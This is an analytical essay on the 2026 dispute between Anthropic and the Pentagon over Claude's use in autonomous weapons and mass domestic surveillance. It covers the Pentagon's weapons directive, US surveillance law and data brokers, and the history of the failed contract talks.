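Defenders of the Pentagon's position can argue that Anthropic's limit duplicates work the department does better. Amodei's statement says the proper guardrails "don't exist today", but it does not mention the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which is a substantial guardrail. An untested language model could not pass an honest review under it. The department also requires that its personnel be able to understand, audit and explain the technology in these weapons, which is hard to do with a large language model. If the department follows its own rules, Anthropic's reliability argument and the directive lead to the same result for now, and the limit restricts the military very little.

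The directive has gaps, however. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair if it means detailed procedures, because the 2023 text requires "rigorous" testing of weapons that contain AI but leaves officials to decide what counts as passing. It also aims to reduce the risk of failure to "acceptable levels", without giving a figure. Its reviewers examine one weapon system at a time, and their criteria do not include how many such weapons one person may command, so the directive barely addresses Amodei's fear about power.

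Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its autonomous weapons policy. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" on the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive is also easy to change. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. On June 5, 2026, three months after Anthropic sued, Trump ordered another revision in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive and required him to review it every year afterwards. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy had never before had a fixed schedule for revision.

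A revision would not necessarily weaken it. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and recommended tighter definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" for very different systems. But Trump's memorandum also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, quoted that phrase in a June 12 letter to Hegseth. He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing, reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and lead to deaths by friendly fire. He also raised a danger that Amodei's statement does not mention: an adversary could provoke a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

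The timing helps Anthropic's case. In February the company could have relied on the directive, and its own limit would have been nearly redundant. By June, the president had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within three months. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" gives a supplier no protection against such a change. A statute would be harder to undo. A Senate committee approved proposed rules in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval alone does not make them law.

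### Will adversaries hold back?

China and Russia may build fully autonomous weapons whatever American companies decide, and Anthropic's refusal could then leave American forces slower or outnumbered. When CBS News raised this with Amodei, he conceded much of it, saying that "we may need to keep up". But he said that the technology was not ready, and that the United States should win in a way that preserves its values. He argued that an enemy's war crimes would not justify American ones, though he added that he was not equating autonomous weapons with war crimes.

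His reply is strongest on reliability, because a Chinese drone swarm does not make Claude better at telling soldiers from farmers. But a country about to lose a war might still prefer an error-prone weapon to none.

It works less well for the other arguments. If autonomous swarms could defeat any military in the world, as Amodei's essay suggests, a democracy that gave them up to keep power dispersed might lose to a dictatorship that had not. Amodei accepts this in the essay, writing that democracies must match and outclass autocracies militarily, and he proposes oversight for the weapons they would then need. His worries about refusal and concentrated power lead him to put conditions on fully autonomous weapons. He refuses them outright only because of the state of the technology.

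Supporters of autonomous weapons also say the weapons keep American soldiers out of danger. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) replies that remote-controlled drones already do this, with a human still deciding when to fire. But if an enemy jams the radio link, a remote-controlled drone is useless and an autonomous one can go on fighting, which is probably the best military argument for removing the human.

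### Approval as a formality

Other critics think the limit permits too much. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, told Scientific American about two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which have reportedly used AI to produce very long lists of targets that a human operator approves before any strike. Such systems don't meet the strict definition of an autonomous weapon, but Asaro thinks the military has still "automated, essentially, the targeting element".

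This objection uses Anthropic's own reasoning against it. If Claude is too unreliable to attack a target on its own, it is also too unreliable to choose one for an officer who has a few seconds to check. The officer will miss many of Claude's errors and is unlikely to refuse an order that is one of hundreds on a list. His involvement therefore loses most of the benefits that Amodei expects from having a human involved.

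Anthropic's statements only partly address the risk that a person will approve AI-proposed targets too hastily. Its complaint tied responsible use to "human oversight", which a rushed signature arguably fails to provide. But the weapons limit, as Amodei defined it, allows software that proposes targets. The Department of Defense's directive has a similar gap. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that only compiles a target list may escape review. CSIS proposes to close the gap by treating the whole AI-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Anthropic could narrow the gap in its own policy by applying its civilian rule on meaningful review to target lists.

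## Why does Anthropic refuse mass domestic surveillance that may be lawful?

Anthropic refuses because it thinks American surveillance law is out of date. Agencies can already buy Americans' personal records without a warrant and use AI to combine them. If the law is the only limit on how the Pentagon uses Claude, the Pentagon may be free to profile everyone in the country. The Pentagon replies that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. That is true of some methods, such as tapping everyone's phone, but not clearly true of buying and combining records, the method Amodei described.

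### The argument from outdated law

Amodei wrote in his February statement that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal today, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His argument rests on the cost of labor. A person's location one afternoon, a list of websites they visited or the name of a friend reveals little by itself. Someone has to combine these records, and agencies used to do that only for people they had a reason to investigate. If an analyst needed one working day per person, profiling the roughly 340 million people in the United States would occupy about 1.4 million analysts for a year. Congress had no need to forbid surveillance that no agency could afford. AI removes most of the labor cost, and with it this practical protection, even though the law has not changed.

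If this is right, the legality of a practice shows only that Congress and the courts have not forbidden it, and they may never have considered it.

The argument has also persuaded at least one critic of Anthropic's politics. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the policy analyst John Peluso wrote that Amodei sometimes reads like a left-wing utopian, but agreed that the law lags behind the technology. He quoted Anthropic's legal complaint, in which the company wrote that the new techniques "would have been unimaginable when Congress enacted the existing frameworks" for surveillance. He added his own example, that the government could assemble a national list of gun owners from bulk data without ever setting up a registry. He wanted Congress to renegotiate what data a company may sell.

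This kind of surveillance already exists without AI. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets users outline an area on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. The example comes from *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, filed in support of Anthropic in the Washington appeal. The groups expect AI to make surveillance "orders of magnitude more comprehensive", but they offer no measurement. Amodei's argument requires only that surveillance become cheap enough for an agency to cover everyone.

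Amodei has a more fundamental objection than outdated law. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and that objection would remain even if Congress updated the law to expressly authorize profiling every American.

### The Fourth Amendment and records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Before a search, the government usually needs a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Whether surveillance requires a warrant therefore depends largely on whether it counts as a search.

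In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for some records they share with a business. United States v. Miller (1976) concerned bank records, and Smith v. Maryland (1979) concerned the phone numbers a suspect had dialed. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. It had a modest effect when people shared few records, but smartphone users now share almost everything with some company.

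The court narrowed the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018), holding that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a person's phone had used. The justices stressed that such records are effortless to compile, cover everyone and let investigators look back in time. Amodei's reasoning about cost is similar.

In June 2026, four months after his statement, the court went further in Chatrie v. United States. Police had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The justices held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, no matter how short a period it covered. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) concluded in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the third-party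 doctrine no longer covers sensitive data that people expose merely by using their phones.

Both decisions concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over. Chatrie, as quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, states that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information". Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that no court has directly decided whether the same protection applies when an agency buys the data.

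### Buying instead of demanding

Data brokers gather personal information from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records and sell it to anyone who pays, including government agencies such as the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In a January 2021 memorandum, the DIA acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which its staff could search with only internal approval. According to the ACLU and CDT, the DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and two other Pentagon bodies have also bought "netflow" records, which log connections between computers and can reveal what someone does on the web.

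Two federal statutes limit how agencies obtain data, but neither explicitly restricts buying it from data brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena before an agency can demand certain data from communications and cloud storage companies, but it does not apply to data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence. It does not explicitly mention purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that they fall outside it.

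The Pentagon's own 2016 rulebook for intelligence work, Manual 5240.01, permits staff to intentionally collect "publicly available" information about US persons if they reasonably believe that a Pentagon function requires it. "Publicly available" includes any information the public can buy, so the rules for collecting a year of someone's movements, if a broker sells them, are much the same as those for collecting a newspaper article.

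A panel advising the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, doubted that comparison in a January 2022 report. It said commercial data today is "more revealing, available on more people (in bulk), less possible to avoid" than traditional public information (quoted in CSIS, 2023). The panel observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had produced the same result. It also warned that officials could misuse the data to pry into private lives. Amodei probably had this report in mind when he wrote that the intelligence community acknowledges the privacy concerns.

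The same report outlined arguments that Carpenter does not restrict data purchases. For example, intelligence work might qualify as a "special need", or the seller's consent might be enough. The Defense Intelligence Agency likewise called Carpenter a narrow decision that does not address such purchases.

Legal scholars dispute this. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) argued against the common assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. Laperruque and Ringrose think Chatrie strengthens that case, because a person whose prayer app secretly sends data to a broker has chosen to share even less than someone who knowingly turns on a location feature. But they don't expect the courts to settle the question quickly. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people can discover a purchase and challenge it, and the Supreme Court ruled in Chatrie more than seven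 years after the warrant was issued.

Since 2024, an ODNI framework has also called for agencies to limit their collection of sensitive data as far as their missions allow, but the agencies judge what they need. They continue to buy commercial data, and in September 2026 ODNI published its first report on how the intelligence agencies acquire it. The report is short, according to Sherman (2026) in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, but it gives figures on purchases of sensitive data and on some of the spending.

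### Section 702 and the bills in Congress

Agencies can also obtain Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American internet and phone companies. A special court approved the general procedures once a year instead of issuing an order for each target. If an American wrote to a target, the agencies could collect that message too. According to the ACLU and CDT, the agencies had nearly 300,000 targets and collected hundreds of millions of communications a year.

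Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), agencies may continue surveillance for up to a year from the approval that the court reportedly gave in March. When that approval runs out, they will generally need an individual court order for each target. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gave its last day as March 17, 2027.

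According to CyberScoop, the court's March opinion blocked the government from using certain tools to analyze communications collected under section 702, and the Justice Department is appealing. It is not public whether those tools used AI. But the ruling is directly relevant to AI because it means a judge can control how agencies analyze section 702 data, as well as how they collect it. Nobody outside the executive branch routinely exercises that control over data that agencies buy.

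Several members of Congress want to address the two problems together. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from obtaining certain commercial data. It is part of a FISA reform bill introduced on March 5, 2026, which BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026) lists as still in committee. Another bill, H.R. 7901, combines that act with a four-year extension of section 702. In the Senate, the SAFE Act from Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin would also stop agencies from using brokers to get around the warrant requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

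None of these had passed by late November, and section 702 still had no replacement. Supporters of section 702 hoped to renew it through the annual defense bill before the new Congress met in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if they waited, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms. Apart from Chatrie, then, the law on purchased data is much as Amodei described it in February.

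### From a weather app to a profile

Suppose a nurse in Ohio, whom nobody suspects of anything, has a weather app on their phone. Most of the individual surveillance techniques in this hypothetical case are already in use.

1. The app contains a broker's code and reports her location throughout the day. A company called X-Mode paid app developers to include such code and sold the results to military customers. The Stored Communications Act restricts what her phone company may give the government, but it does not cover the broker.

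2. A Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of movements for every phone in her city that the broker tracks. If it demanded these records from a phone company, it would need a warrant under Carpenter and Chatrie. Whether it needs one to buy them is unsettled, and agencies have taken the view that it does not. Manual 5240.01 applies, but its test is only whether the agency reasonably believes that it needs the data.

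3. The records carry no names. An AI system notices that one phone spends its nights at a particular house and its working hours at a hospital, checks property records and the hospital's website, and finds the nurse. A federal appeals court remarked in 2021 that a few points of someone's location history are almost always enough to identify them. The agency may require a supervisor's approval for the search, but no statute clearly requires a judge's.

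4. The system adds purchased netflow records. They suggest that someone at her address has visited the websites of a labor union and a depression clinic. If the agency demanded her browsing records from her internet provider, the Stored Communications Act would require some form of legal process, and Chatrie might require a warrant. Neither clearly applies to a purchase.

5. To find her contacts, the system lists the phones that regularly spend evenings near hers and compares their owners with her public friends on social media. It needs no warrant to read public posts. If her cousin in Istanbul is a section 702 target, the government may also hold their emails. Staff at some agencies can search for her name in that collection without a warrant, under procedures that the surveillance court has approved.

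6. The system writes a profile with her name, home, employer, friends, union sympathies and possible illness. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which could include union activity, but makes an exception for authorized law enforcement. No statute requires a warrant for combining records that the agency already has. A constitutional challenge would be strongest at this point, since the justices in Carpenter worried about what compiled records reveal, but the outcome is uncertain.

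7. The agency repeats the process for every other phone in the data. None of the rules above limits how many profiles it may make.

AI is used mostly from the third step onward, where the law is least restrictive. Surveillance law mainly regulates how the government gets information, so few rules limit what an agency can infer from records once it has bought them.

The biggest weakness is that the profile may be wrong. Someone else in the house may have visited the clinic's website, and the phone often near the nurse's may belong to a neighbor she has never met. The ACLU and CDT point to face recognition, where mistaken matches have led police to wrongly arrest at least 12 people. Human analysts make such mistakes too, but an agency that profiles millions of people cannot check each profile by hand.

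### The Pentagon's reply

Pentagon officials, including Emil Michael, answered that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the Pentagon has no plans for any. Some outside experts found this plausible. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in American law.

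The first half of the reply is too broad. Wittes (2026) pointed out in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Targeting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be flagrantly illegal. But Wittes knows of no law against filming road traffic from the air, and he considers it legal to compare the faces of everyone approaching the Pentagon with pictures of known terrorists.

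The nurse's case falls between these. Under the government's reading of the law, the agency needs no warrant at any step, though a court might one day disagree. If the Pentagon counts her profile as mass surveillance, it can't also say that all mass surveillance is clearly illegal. If it uses the term only for illegal programs, its assurance is true but doesn't protect her. The assurance would become more accurate if the courts extended Chatrie to purchased data, or if Congress passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.

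The Pentagon's statement about its plans is harder to test. No public document shows that it meant to profile Americans with Claude. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) inferred from reporting on the failed talks that the government wants to use AI on purchased data, but that is a privacy advocate's reading of one newspaper story. Matthew Guariglia, who studies police surveillance, suggested looking at what the government can do now, because the uses tend to come later. By that standard, the Pentagon already has the main things it would need for such profiling. Its statement may be sincere, but it would not bind the next secretary of defense.

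Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit but would change its limit. He would bar the use of Claude for covert bulk acquisition of Americans' data, even where that is legal, but let it analyze whatever the government has lawfully acquired. He warned that Anthropic's limit might otherwise block the study of vaccination records, or of where Americans live in an area that the military is thinking of bombing. The concern is reasonable, but his solution would permit most of what happens in the nurse's example. An agency can buy a dataset without AI but needs AI to turn it into profiles, which is the use that worries Amodei. A ban on profiling individuals in bulk would prevent that use while still allowing disease statistics.

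### The civil liberties brief

The ACLU and CDT filed their brief on March 16, 2026, to support Anthropic's request that the D.C. Circuit suspend the designation. They argued that the government may not punish the company for its warnings about surveillance, because those warnings were speech on a matter of great public concern. To show why the subject matters, they said that officials have often stretched the law in secret, which gives a further reason to distrust the phrase "all lawful uses."

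The best example is the NSA's phone records program. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. For nearly a decade, officials interpreted this to cover records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, reasoning that a few might prove useful. The public learned of the program only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Government lawyers had also secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping program after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

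People who suspect the government is watching them also have trouble getting a court to decide whether the surveillance is legal. The government seldom notifies them, so they struggle to prove that the surveillance affected them. Even if they can prove it, the government may ask the judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. A contract that permits all lawful uses therefore leaves the Pentagon, in practice, to decide for itself most questions about whether surveillance is legal.

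The groups are advocates, and their forecasts about AI are less certain than their account of past events. Much of the brief describes what AI could do, and most of its examples of AI in use come from the immigration and border agencies, not the Pentagon. But the argument about secret interpretation is strong because it draws on documented cases and doesn't depend on assumptions about future technology. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reported that the ACLU and other organizations made the same case to the California court in June.

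In a footnote to the brief, the groups also criticize Anthropic. They note that the company reportedly did not object to Claude being used on information collected under FISA, which may include Americans' messages from section 702, and write that this raises questions about where Anthropic draws its line. Anthropic could answer that section 702 targets particular foreigners and that Congress repeatedly approved it. But Congress designed section 702 in 2008, long before models like Claude could read millions of messages, so by Amodei's own argument Congress's approval may not settle the matter.

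### People who are not Americans

Some critics, especially outside the United States, object that the limit protects Americans, who need it less than foreigners do. A data broker's file on a nurse in Nairobi can be as revealing as one on a nurse in Ohio. Under Amodei's statement, the Pentagon could use Claude to profile the nurse in Nairobi as long as the work counts as lawful foreign intelligence. She can't vote out the officials who watch her, and American courts give foreigners abroad little or no protection under the Fourth Amendment.

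There is a case for treating domestic and foreign surveillance differently. A government can arrest, tax and prosecute its own residents, and it can use profiles of them to break up an opposition before an election. Amodei's objection concerns this danger to democracy, which is smaller when a government spies on people it does not rule. Democracies also need to learn what hostile states are planning, and they can't do that if they need consent from the people they spy on.

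This justifies spying on foreign officials and armed groups better than it justifies profiling a whole foreign population. An agency gains little security from knowing which clinic the nurse in Nairobi visits. Anthropic could have kept supporting foreign intelligence while refusing the bulk profiling of ordinary people anywhere. It has not explained publicly why it drew the line at Americans. The reason may be that a company that sells to intelligence agencies would find a worldwide limit much harder to negotiate.

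The exception for foreigners also weakens the protection for Americans. Brokers sell datasets that contain records on both groups. The ACLU and CDT describe how agencies acquire these datasets citing foreign intelligence, treat the collection of Americans' records as unintentional, and often keep those records. If an analyst asks Claude to search such a dataset for foreign spies, Claude will also read Americans' records.

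## Why did the Pentagon reject the limits, and how did the talks fail?

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier setting limits on the military beyond those in the law. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying in February that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". In three months of talks, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions other than those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon offered some wording on those two, but Anthropic thought it left the department free to ignore them. Hegseth set a deadline and then carried out one of his two threats.

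### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, and judges can stop some of what the military does, but a supplier's chief executive is not accountable to voters for his view of how to fight a war. In a February 27 post reproduced by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, even if Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, he should ask Congress to change it, like any other citizen.

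Michael compared Claude to an aircraft in a podcast interview, partly transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). He said that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the seller doesn't decide where it may fly. The comparison works well against the surveillance limit, which is largely a judgment about what the customer ought to do. It works less well against the weapons limit, because aircraft makers do tell buyers what a plane can't safely do. Still, an air force can decide to take that risk in an emergency, and Anthropic wanted a contract that would not let the Pentagon do the same with Claude.

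The Pentagon also argued that officers can't stop mid-operation to interpret a supplier's terms. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," the official told Albergotti. Salamander, a blogger who once planned operations at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, recognized the problem from Afghanistan, where governments attached their own conditions to the troops they sent. Planners might be able to send only 100 of the 2,500 soldiers in a district into combat. Michael thought negotiating exceptions in advance would not help much. The New American quotes him as saying that he could not predict "for the next 20 years" everything the military might use AI for.

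The Afghan example also shows why one exception might lead to others. If Anthropic kept two limits, its competitors could ask for different ones, and a system that combined several companies' models would have to comply with every company's limits. A uniform "all lawful uses" clause avoids this problem.

These arguments are strongest against long, vague restrictions. Michael said that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, he found 25 pages of them, including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and defense against a missile attack. But Anthropic agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions, and the arguments are weaker against the two that remain. A commander facing an incoming missile doesn't need to profile Americans in bulk, so urgency is little reason to reject the surveillance limit.

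The accountability argument also depends on someone holding the Pentagon to the law, and much of that work falls to the Pentagon's own lawyers. According to TribLive, Hegseth told Fox News weeks after he took office that he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not act as roadblocks. A supplier that trusted the Pentagon's lawyers to say no would have had less reason to insist on its own limits.

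### Hegseth's January directive

Hegseth had made the Pentagon's position official on January 9, in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order did not mention Anthropic, but once it was issued, Michael could hardly accept the company's two limits unless Hegseth made an exception.

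The directive also contains an answer to Anthropic's argument about reliability. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that don't reliably do what people intend. He wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. So he could agree with Anthropic that Claude makes mistakes and still disagree about whether to wait before using it.

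Two parts of the directive give some support to Anthropic's worries. Hegseth ordered an "Agent Network" project for AI-enabled battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project brings AI close to the decision to strike, though it need not involve a weapon without human control. He also told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth did not say whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, but if it can, "any lawful use" offers no protection.

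### What the emails show

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The emails became public on June 30 in a filing in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, and The Wall Street Journal reported them first. In them, the two men stayed polite but argued about different things. Amodei kept returning to what Claude could safely do, and Michael to who should decide.

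On December 4, the two sides also held a meeting that they still argue about. Michael asked what would happen if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. People close to the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract language allowed missile defense. Albergotti's report describes a hypersonic missile, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and cites a source who placed the conversation in January.

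Michael has repeated his version under oath and in interviews, and says 20 people heard the exchange. In his March 2 memorandum, he accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He explained the charge in a court declaration three weeks later, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him at the December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Perhaps Amodei offered to work out exceptions as cases arose and Michael took this as a demand that the Pentagon ask for permission.

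The talks then stalled, partly because Amodei fell ill. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) dates the restart to January 14, when Michael wrote to Amodei after weeks of delay. Michael hoped they were "closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). Hegseth had signed his directive five days earlier.

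Amodei replied on January 15, explaining his proposed limits in detail. He wrote that Anthropic based them on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Michael called the proposal "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", after which the lawyers could draft the terms. He also refused to treat defensive weapons separately, writing that the Pentagon makes "no distinction" between defensive and offensive ones. Michael would have had little reason to write this unless Amodei had offered to treat defense differently, which makes Anthropic's account of the missile question more believable.

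Amodei objected that "all lawful uses" would still allow the surveillance that worried him, because American law permits some domestic surveillance. Michael asked him to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered Anthropic's help in moving to another supplier if the Pentagon decided that the company was the wrong one.

By mid-February, the two sides were arguing over drafts. On the night of February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language, in an email that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Newspapers were covering the dispute by then, and both men complained about the publicity. Michael also spoke to reporters that month, telling them that an AI company can't sell to the department and then not let its product "do Department of War things".

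Dellinger also points out that Michael owned stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. The official who spoke to Albergotti said xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Michael's stock is a reason to read his account with some care, but it does not explain the Pentagon's position, which Hegseth had set for every supplier.

### The ultimatum of February 24

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the February 24 meeting to the district court, and nobody has disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had tampered with it. Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use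 Claude to automate missile defense.

Hegseth finally gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its affiliates and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits. It was doubtful that the act could be used this way. Albergotti thought the Pentagon would probably get its way by using the act, but that Anthropic might argue in court that the act does not apply to software.

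The Pentagon's dependence on Claude helps explain the threats. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defense leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and saw the danger of losing access. Michael said in the podcast that the department was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others.

### Do the two threats contradict each other?

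The Daily Beast reported that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

A product can be both essential and risky. A hospital may depend on a generator whose maker it distrusts, and the distrust matters more as the dependence grows. If Hegseth feared only that Anthropic might withdraw Claude at a bad moment, he could consistently call Claude both.

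But section 3252 is aimed at sabotage. An official who sincerely expected Anthropic to commit sabotage would not force it to keep supplying software for classified networks, since an unwilling supplier has more reason to do harm. Judge Lin reasoned similarly in her August ruling, treating the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would poison its model.

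The measures would also have opposite effects, because the act would have kept Claude on military networks and the designation would take it off. According to Heck, Hegseth presented them as alternatives. That makes sense as pressure, since Anthropic could either supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, willingly or not, or lose the business of the Pentagon and its partners. The official who spoke to Albergotti described both as consequences of a refusal, which is harder to make sense of, because the government would have forced Anthropic to provide a product while banning it from the government's own systems.

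So Amodei's charge is too strong as a point of logic, but it is fair as a criticism of the Pentagon's sincerity, because Hegseth could not have believed everything that the two measures require at the same time. The Pentagon's later progress also suggests that it needed neither measure. By September it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It might have managed this with the help Amodei had offered.

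### The last drafts

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. In an email on February 26, Amodei told Michael that the wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic said publicly that day that the language was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, 2026). By that description, the Pentagon's draft did mention the limits, and the two sides disagreed about how firmly the draft would bind the Pentagon to them. Anthropic also said that it was not walking away from the talks (O'Brien, 2026).

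Michael responded publicly that Amodei had a "God-complex". By then he had less need of a deal with Anthropic, because OpenAI's chief executive had called him on February 25 to begin separate talks, according to The Decoder.

According to press reports, the last obstacle was bulk data on Americans. The reports said that the Pentagon agreed on February 27 to remove some qualifying words from its draft, which relieved Anthropic's negotiators. That afternoon they learned that the Pentagon still wanted Claude to analyze data collected in bulk from Americans, such as search histories, movements and credit card purchases. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards.

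Amodei gave a similar account in an internal memo to his staff the same day. According to a summary by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he wrote that late in the talks the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a clause about the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". This also fits his earlier emails and his public argument that the purchase and analysis of Americans' records is the main gap in the law. But the memo is Anthropic's account, and the press reports seem to rely on people who knew the company's side, so they do not independently confirm each other.

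Michael gives a different account of how the talks ended. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic "just couldn't get there" and accused it of leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that the leaks focused on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the talks had covered many other issues. The leaks may have focused on those two because Anthropic had conceded most of the others.

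The talks continued after February 27 but did not lead to a deal. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei another draft. After reading Anthropic's latest version, he wrote, "I think we are very close here," and added that he was running out of time. That day, Anthropic received the formal notices, and a news site published Amodei's memorandum, in which he had called much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying "just straight up lies".

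The talks therefore probably broke down over bulk data on February 27, though the evidence comes from one side. That dispute may not be why they failed for good. If Michael meant what he wrote on March 4, the two sides were close to agreement by then, and the designation and the quarrel around it did more to prevent a deal than any clause. Neither the press reports nor Amodei's memorandum described the weapons limit as the final obstacle, so the negotiators may have come closer on weapons than their public statements suggested.

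### How defense and technology leaders judged the demand

Few people denied that the Pentagon could switch suppliers. When she issued the injunction in March, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "everyone, including Anthropic" agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. Critics objected to the threats and the punishment, and the two courts later disagreed about whether these were legal.

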